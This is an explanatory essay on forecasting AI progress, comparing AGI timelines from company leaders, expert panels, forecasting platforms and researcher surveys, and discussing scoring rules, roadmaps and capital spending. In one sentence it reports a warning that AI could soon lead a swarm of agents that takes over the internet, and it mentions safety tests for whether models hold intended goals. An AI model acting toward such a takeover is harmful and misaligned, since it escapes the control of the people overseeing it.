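# Combining company roadmaps, expert views and observed trends to forecast AI progress

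## What is being forecast and how far apart the forecasts are

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach specified levels of ability and how that will affect work, the economy and society. Most of the public argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The forecasters include executives of AI companies, researchers who answer surveys, people experienced in forecasting elections and wars, and analysts who extrapolate from measurements. In late 2026, some of them expected AGI in 2027 and others expected it around the middle of the century.

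The late dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and they usually have no special knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the early dates, which come from the AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress.

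Two co-founders of Google DeepMind are also near the early end. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, told WSJ Magazine in October that he expects AGI within three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports this forecast and his definition of AGI. Shane Legg was still "comfortable" in September with his estimate of a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. His definition comes from an article published some months earlier, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025).

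| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | A commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, on the same condition | The same |
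| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | A "superhuman AI researcher": a company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform |

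### Reading a date

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each possible year and to "never", with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This is called a probability distribution. Adding up the probabilities from today through a given year gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year when this total reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%. Such cut-offs are called quantiles.

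In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The distribution is skewed toward later years, with seven years between the lower quartile and the median and eleven between the median and the upper quartile. Many AI forecasts are skewed this way, since an event cannot arrive earlier than now but can be delayed indefinitely. The single most likely year (the mode) then usually falls before the median. Lifland (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that several newspapers had compared his group's old modal year with its new median, and so had overstated how far the group's forecast had moved.

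The LEAP median dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panellists' median probability for that was 80%. The typical expert therefore sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). In the same way, the experts' upper quartile, 2065, becomes a 60% chance. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate answers need not match any one person's view, but the unconditional date is certainly later than the headline date.

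A panel's median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half the variation in answers to identical questions.

### Different events under one name

Forecasts of 2027 and 2050 may differ partly because people are forecasting different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people deploy it in widely used products and workflows. Finally it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security.

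The superhuman AI researcher belongs to the capability stage, because a company could have one for months and sell nothing. Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts are also about capability. LEAP's definition is closer to deployment, because it requires the system to be on sale and its running cost to stay under a cap. (Strictly, the panellists were forecasting when more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists.) None of the rows is a forecast of economic change.

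The stages can be far apart. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also warn against assuming the same lag for software, given that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In March 2024 Legg still gave even odds of AGI by 2028 but called its practical deployment "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, as ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported. Alexander estimates the length of a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten.

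Definitions also differ in how capable the AI must be and across how many tasks. Legg's minimal AGI has to match a typical person, while LEAP's definition requires it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures Project's second milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work; its members put the chance of reaching this before 2028 at 35–65%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use every interface available to a person working remotely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces the term to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A superhuman AI researcher must also be extremely capable, but only in AI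 research.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is about as demanding as anyone's. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is much closer to Legg's "full AGI", which includes feats such as developing new scientific theories. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, that puts full AGI between 2030 and 2033, whereas Hassabis's forecast of two to three years implies 2028 or 2029. For similar definitions of AGI, then, Hassabis's forecast is the earlier of the two, although the table does not give that impression at first glance.

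The forecasting platform Metaculus provides something close to a controlled comparison, because large crowds on the same site forecast AI under two definitions. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036 for the latter. Even the stricter definition is an odd fit for most purposes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that it includes general robotic abilities, which currently lag, and leaves out long-running independent work and scientific insight, so an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

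A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a much larger gap. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain by the definitions because, as 80,000 Hours remarks, occupations are just bundles of tasks. Some respondents may have been picturing jobs that people will keep whatever machines can do, such as the priesthood, and some may not have thought carefully about the question. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

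### What a shared definition leaves open

The forecasts in the table would still differ widely if they used the same definitions. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would easily meet LEAP's ability requirement for AGI. To count as AGI for LEAP, it would still have to go on sale, come in under the cost cap and convince half the panel. Those steps might take a few years, but it is hard to see how they could take twenty.

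Some of the remainder is a matter of timing. The LEAP panellists answered in spring. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single reason for their new dates. But it moved them by a few years at most. In August their most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. An update of that size would leave most LEAP experts well into the 2040s. (The institute's own August survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt with the benefits of AI.)

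Some people also share a definition and still disagree. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) adopts the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January and concludes that AGI will not come this decade. Hassabis had said five to ten years when he gave that definition, and was saying roughly 2030 by the time Marcus wrote. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the AI Futures Project's forecast and kept its definition of a superhuman AI researcher. He accepted that the METR report pointed to earlier dates, but still put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

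Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret the evidence. Two people can expect the same scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) but draw different conclusions about AGI because one thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it managing much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply.

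People disagree about AI's economic effects even when they are asked to assume the same capabilities. Klement (2026), in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues presented three scenarios for AI in 2030 to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year under the rapid scenario.

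### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust. If she gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 and it doesn't arrive, she was not necessarily wrong, because she left a 35% chance that it wouldn't. It takes many resolved questions to check whether she is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely come true, and similarly for other probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The horizons ran from hours to years, so the result is only indirect support for a forecast about 2050.

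Calibration alone is also too easy. Someone who gives every day the local average chance of rain will be well calibrated and useless for deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score rewards being informative as well. For a yes-or-no event it is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives minimal AGI before 2028 a 65% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%:

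| Stated probability | Score if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 | (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225 |
| 10% | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters are then compared on their average score over many questions. Squaring the error gives them a reason to state what they believe. If someone's real belief is $q$ and she states $p$, her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $p = q$. With a real belief of 65%, her expected score is 0.2275 if she is honest and 0.29 if she rounds up to 90% to sound decisive.

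### Kinds of source, and two senses of hedging

The forecasts in the table come from three kinds of sources. Hassabis and Legg work at a company trying to build the AI being forecast, so their dates belong with company roadmaps, meaning dated statements of what a company or industry plans or expects to achieve. LEAP and Metaculus collect the judgement of many people. The AI Futures Project builds models on measured trends, including METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate). These categories overlap, because a forecast based on a model can also include judgement. Lifland distinguishes a model's output from an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adds the forecaster's own adjustments, and the 2027 date in the table includes such adjustments.

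Anyone who combines company roadmaps, expert views and observed trends will be told to hedge, which in one sense means keeping the forecast as wide as the evidence requires. This is different from being vague. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each, where lower is better, and will do worse overall than someone who knows a little more and gives probabilities that reflect it.

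The other sense is about choosing actions that do tolerably well across the whole range of the forecast. Either sense can apply without the other. A ministry can publish a wide range of dates and then fund a programme that only makes sense if AGI arrives after 2040, while an investor who is nearly sure AGI will arrive in 2027 can still keep a pension. Mowshowitz thinks it is a bad plan to assume the world has longer than 2027, and also a bad plan to bet on 2027 with no fallback if things take longer.

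## Company roadmaps and what company leaders say

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's leaders said they wanted an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Journalists interpreted this differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern* described it as a goal, while The Information called it a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* presented the intern as something OpenAI had said it would provide to the general public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the dates "internal goals" in his written recap and added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

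The word "roadmap" covers both what a company plans and what it expects, so the two are easily confused. A target is what people are trying to do. Managers often set targets they expect to miss, because a hard target concentrates effort, so OpenAI's target of March 2028 may be far from its median date. The target does show where the company is sending its researchers and computers. A prediction is what someone believes will happen, and it is most useful with a probability attached. Investors put money on a company's promises and can sue if the promises mislead them, so lawyers help to write them. A report describes work already done, which an outsider could in principle check.

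### OpenAI's dates for automated research

OpenAI's prediction for March 2028 is less ambitious than its target for that date. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed the automated researcher among the company's three main goals. But they said only that they believed "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "may" be done by AI systems alongside human researchers by March 2028. A laboratory where AI did a third of the research would fit that description, even if it had nothing most people would call a true automated researcher. This prediction is probably a better guide than the target to what OpenAI expects.

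The target date for OpenAI's automated research intern has passed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI reported that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

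OpenAI published some of its measurements. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. This measures how much the agents run and gives little indication of what they achieve. The company also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a checkable outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

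All this fits the definition, which allows for human direction, but many people would expect an "intern" to be able to work alone for a week. The definition also leaves out the one concrete specification in Altman's 2025 recap, that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the processors used for AI). So OpenAI's report is good evidence that its agents do a lot of research work, but weaker evidence that the company can forecast accurately, since it kept control of what would count as success.

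### Anthropic's predictions and its securities filing

Anthropic's leaders have made plainer predictions, although the wording keeps changing. In the October 2024 essay that introduced the term "powerful AI", Dario Amodei wrote that such Nobel-level systems "could come as early as 2026". Five months later, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In its summary of them, Anthropic cited Amodei's essay but presented the early possibility as the expected date: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

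In June 2025 co-founder Jack Clark told a committee of the US House of Representatives that powerful AI "could be buildable" in the same period (Clark, 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). This claim is weaker again, since a company may be able to build something without having built it. Sarma and colleagues record that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted models at the level of a Nobel laureate in multiple fields within one to two years. That window ends in January 2028, so its end had moved later by most of a year in ten months.

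None of these statements came with a probability. Without one, "could" is very hard to score. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A person might reasonably issue that warning at 10% or at 60%. (On how leaders' forecasts have done overall, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges them slightly too optimistic over the preceding 18 months.)

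A company preparing to sell shares has to disclose what could hurt the buyers, and "risk factors" fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. Anthropic may be sued if it leaves out a risk with a 5% chance of happening, and including one takes only a paragraph, so listing a risk doesn't mean that the company thinks it likely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for managing the risks of its own models, contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought at baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and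 the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. It is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It gave as grounds the models it expected to build and how fast its work was advancing overall, and not anything its existing models had shown. In a technical report dated 9 November, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

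"We have met this threshold" is largely a prediction, though it is worded as a report. The rule is sensible because by the time faster progress appears in benchmark scores, the research that produced it is over, and a company that waits for proof will take its precautions late. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, because the company didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Still, the policy requires extra work once the threshold is met, including records of critical AI development and systematic tests of whether models have the intended goals, so the claim is better evidence of sincere belief than a remark in an interview.

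### What companies know that outsiders don't

80,000 Hours argues that people shouldn't entirely discount what company leaders say, however keen those leaders are to promote their work, because nobody else sees as much of the next generation of systems. The clearest example comes from METR's November investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace. With the internal models included, that explanation no longer held, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

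The numerical gain is smaller than it sounds, because the old estimate was well inside the 95% confidence interval around 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8). The private data did more to establish what kind of change had happened than how large it was. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

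Companies also know the results of failed or partial training runs, and how much computing power they have on order. A company with an unreleased model can see perhaps several months ahead. Its orders for chips and data centres help it foresee the next few years, but only the inputs to research. Neither helps it predict whether some obstacle will appear in 2031. Insiders can also be slow to recognise what is happening inside their own companies. Anthropic, for example, admitted that it had missed past accelerations. It seems right to listen to companies most closely about the coming year, and to give them much less of an edge over informed outsiders on dates in the 2030s.

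### Capital spending as an implied forecast

Capital spending is an implied forecast, because a company that orders ten years of computing power must have some view of what the computing will be worth. Sarma and colleagues estimate from 2025 plans that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. That is about 600 times what Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade.

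Figures from 2026 for single companies are on a similar scale. Google announced plans to raise 80 billion dollars for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to pay about 450 billion dollars for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This includes 111 billion to Google, 110 billion to Amazon and 31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly 800 billion. In October 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about 1.4 trillion dollars for some 30 gigawatts of computing capacity.

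The argument for taking these sums seriously is that building data centres costs far more than making optimistic statements. Sarma and colleagues call the spending "skin in the game" that distinguishes the present from earlier waves of hype. An executive who privately thought AI was about to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. The spending is therefore decent evidence that the optimism is sincere, but it is much harder to derive a probability or a date from it.

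Suppose a data centre costs $c$. It will be worth $V$ if powerful AI arrives while it is running and only $v$ if AI remains an ordinary product. Suppose also that a company without the data centre would lose $L$ from its existing business if powerful AI arrived and its rivals had the capacity to exploit it. If $p$ is the probability of powerful AI, building pays on average when

$$pV + (1-p)v - c > -pL, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c - v}{V + L - v}.$$

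With invented values of $c = 100$, $v = 60$ and $V = 300$, and no fear of rivals ($L = 0$), the company should build if it thinks powerful AI is more than 17% likely. If falling behind would cost it 200 ($L = 200$), that threshold drops to 9%. A decision to build therefore implies a minimum probability that the company assigns to powerful AI, but fear of rivals lowers that minimum. Anthropic's filing fits this reading. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

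Signing the contracts may not require a belief in powerful AI. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, 450 billion dollars is 45 to 64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 16.8 billion, or about 67 billion at an annual rate, which would already cover those payments if the company had no other costs. Because it has other costs and commitments, it needs sales to keep growing, but it could expect that growth without expecting a Nobel-level AI in 2027.

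Sarma and colleagues also point out that the firms making the largest investments often make the boldest claims about dates. A bold forecast helps to justify the spending, and people then cite the spending as support for the forecast. Anyone combining sources should therefore not count a chief executive's date and the same company's construction budget as two separate pieces of evidence. The big technology firms may also have few other investments as attractive, in which case their spending partly reflects how much cash they have.

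### How a forecast became the chip industry's plan

Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast helping to bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published an article in the magazine *Electronics* about how many components manufacturers could most economically put on a chip. The number had roughly doubled each year and stood at about 60. Moore projected that it would keep doubling each year for ten years, a roughly thousandfold increase that gave 65,000 components in 1975. That year he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years, which became the usual version of Moore's law.

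At first this was only an extrapolation from a handful of points, but the industry could use it to coordinate. Making a new generation of chips requires new lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), materials and design software, mostly from different firms that must start work years ahead. These firms need to finish at about the same time, because a supplier that is two years late holds up everyone else and one that is two years early has no customers. From 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, brought companies, universities and government laboratories together to write a common roadmap.

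The planners took Moore's law as the baseline and listed what each technology would have to achieve by each date, marking the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Researchers and funders could then concentrate on those gaps. By the end of the 1990s the exercise had become international.

Competition gave firms another reason to meet the published dates. Each firm could see from the schedule roughly what its rivals would have and when, so it treated the schedule as a minimum and tried to beat it. The 1994 edition assumed three years between generations of chips, but by the late 1990s leading manufacturers were introducing a new generation every two years. Moore said in 1996 that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knows that a firm that doesn't keep up with it will fall behind. Sarma and colleagues use this case to argue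 that a forecast can be useful for coordination.

The trend slowed in stages. In the mid-2000s, smaller transistors stopped bringing much higher speeds for the same power, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead. Density kept rising, but each generation cost more and took longer. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that its generations were now about two and a half years apart, and its next one then arrived years late. Only three companies kept competing to make the most advanced chips. Names such as "7-nanometre" no longer matched any particular dimension on the chip, so marketing departments could keep to the old schedule after engineers had fallen behind it. The international roadmap's last edition appeared in 2016, and a successor covered computing systems more broadly.

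### How far AI resembles the chip industry

Of the conditions in chipmaking, rivalry carries over to AI most clearly. AI companies, like chipmakers, build partly because they believe their competitors will. Suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres also use demand forecasts to help decide years in advance what to provide. Something like a self-fulfilling roadmap is therefore plausible for the inputs to AI. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and a company can plan to continue that trend by placing orders.

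The outputs are harder to plan. AI companies have no agreed unit of general intelligence to measure progress with, as chipmakers had with transistor counts. Altman said of the March 2028 goal that OpenAI would rather define what an automated researcher means than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it carries the same risk as the nanometre labels, because OpenAI could apply the name on schedule to a system that doesn't live up to it. AI roadmaps also have no equivalent of the marked gaps in chip roadmaps. Chip planners could list the performance each machine needed for the next generation, but nobody can list with similar confidence what stands between current models and AGI.

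The chip roadmap was also public, and firms shared it so that others could keep pace. AI companies keep the equivalent information secret, and sometimes consider it dangerous to release. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that full disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Company targets can still spur rivals on, but they can't coordinate an industry's research in as much detail as the chip roadmap did.

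Finally, chipmakers all wanted to stay on the curve, but AI companies may not. In September 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after a security incident. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59% in a week, but researchers used the freed machines for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company's dates therefore depend partly on whether it still wants to meet them, and a decision to slow down may delay them by less than it first appears.

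## Surveys of researchers, expert panels and professional associations

Most AI researchers have no product to launch or shares to sell, though they have other incentives. Surveys are the usual way to find out what they expect. An early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The respondents' median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

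Later surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, set a harder test, in which machines must beat human workers at every task. AI Impacts has asked authors at leading AI conferences and journals nearly identical questions four times. The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

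| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 17 years earlier over the next two. AI Impacts expanded its pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, which could explain part of that year's shift, but it used the same six in 2024 and the date still moved five years earlier.

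Respondents gave the newest answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026. A journal published the October 2023 answers in 2025. These surveys therefore record what AI researchers thought before companies handed much of their research work to AI agents.

### Who answered

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Both rates are ordinary for such a long mailing list. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

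A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague (in 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress"). It also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part. Those who did take part expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so a fuller sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

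A sample with more staff from the leading AI companies might also give earlier forecasts. These companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to build its list, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks their researchers are probably underrepresented. Sarma and colleagues raise a bias in the other direction, which surveying different AI researchers can't correct: people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can do.

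Most public criticism has focused on the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar, rather than on the forecast dates. The 2023 median of 5% made headlines, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed it. AI Impacts replied that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median, so worried specialists can't have produced it. This is a good reply on extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the dates are biased.

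### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks about the same level of ability in terms of occupations instead of tasks. The 2023 median forecast for this "full automation of labour" was 2116, 69 years later than the one for HLMI. In 2024 it was 2098, still 56 years later than the HLMI median, and the survey team can't fully explain the gap.

Jobs that people might reserve for other people, such as the priesthood, shouldn't explain why the forecast is as late as 2116. Both questions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

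Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that the two dates make no sense together, because they imply that machines could do every task, including AI research, and still be unable to do some occupation for another two generations. AI Impacts had randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so hardly anyone had contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should give similar answers to questions that mean the same thing.

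The lead-ups to the two questions differ in two ways. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour question doesn't, so a few respondents may have allowed for wars or bans when answering it. More importantly, before respondents answer the labour question, they estimate dates for particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. By the time they reach "all occupations", they have hard cases in mind, and the date for all occupations is the date for the hardest one. The date for "every task" is likewise the date for the hardest task, but respondents who haven't just been thinking about surgeons may picture typical tasks instead.

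If that is what happened, the later date is in one way the more careful answer. But it could equally be too late, because people who picture a present-day surgeon can easily forget how much else would have changed by then. We can't tell from the surveys which is true.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also splits its respondents at random in another way. In the fixed-probabilities version, they give the number of years until an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will have happened after 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for full automation of labour). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median raw answers from 2023:

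| Event | Years until a stated probability | Probability after a stated number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10%: 5 years; 50%: 20 years; 90%: 50 years | 10 years: 10%; 20 years: 30%; 40 years: 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 10%: 40 years; 50%: 70 years; 90%: 100 years | 10 years: 0%; 20 years: 2%; 50 years: 10% |

Researchers who were asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043. Those who were asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance by that year and didn't reach 50% until 2063. This twenty-year gap between two reasonable ways of asking is larger than the change in the published forecast between 2022 and 2024. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts throughout the survey. One possible reason is that respondents who have to name a year for "10% likely" must concede that the event could come fairly soon, whereas those asked for the probability "after 10 years"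 can enter zero.

To calculate the published median date for each event, analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives a full probability distribution. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves skewed toward later dates. Its shape depends on only two numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually misses the third. In one case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The analysts then average everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The published median is the date when this average reaches 50%.

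Adamczewski found that the final curve depends heavily on how the answers are averaged and only slightly on the misfits. Suppose three people give an event a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by 2050. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The real answers on full automation of labour were fairly similar, with most people giving very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060 and a minority giving high ones. Taking the mean of the years instead would not work, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers, which made the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation 784,000 years.

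Adamczewski also treated the task and occupation questions as two versions of one question and combined them. The same survey then gives three different pictures:

| Curve from the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

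His recalculation gives 2110 for full automation, compared with the published figure of 2116. He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, so there is no special reason to treat 2073 as what researchers believe. He is much more confident that reports should show the spread of answers. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%.

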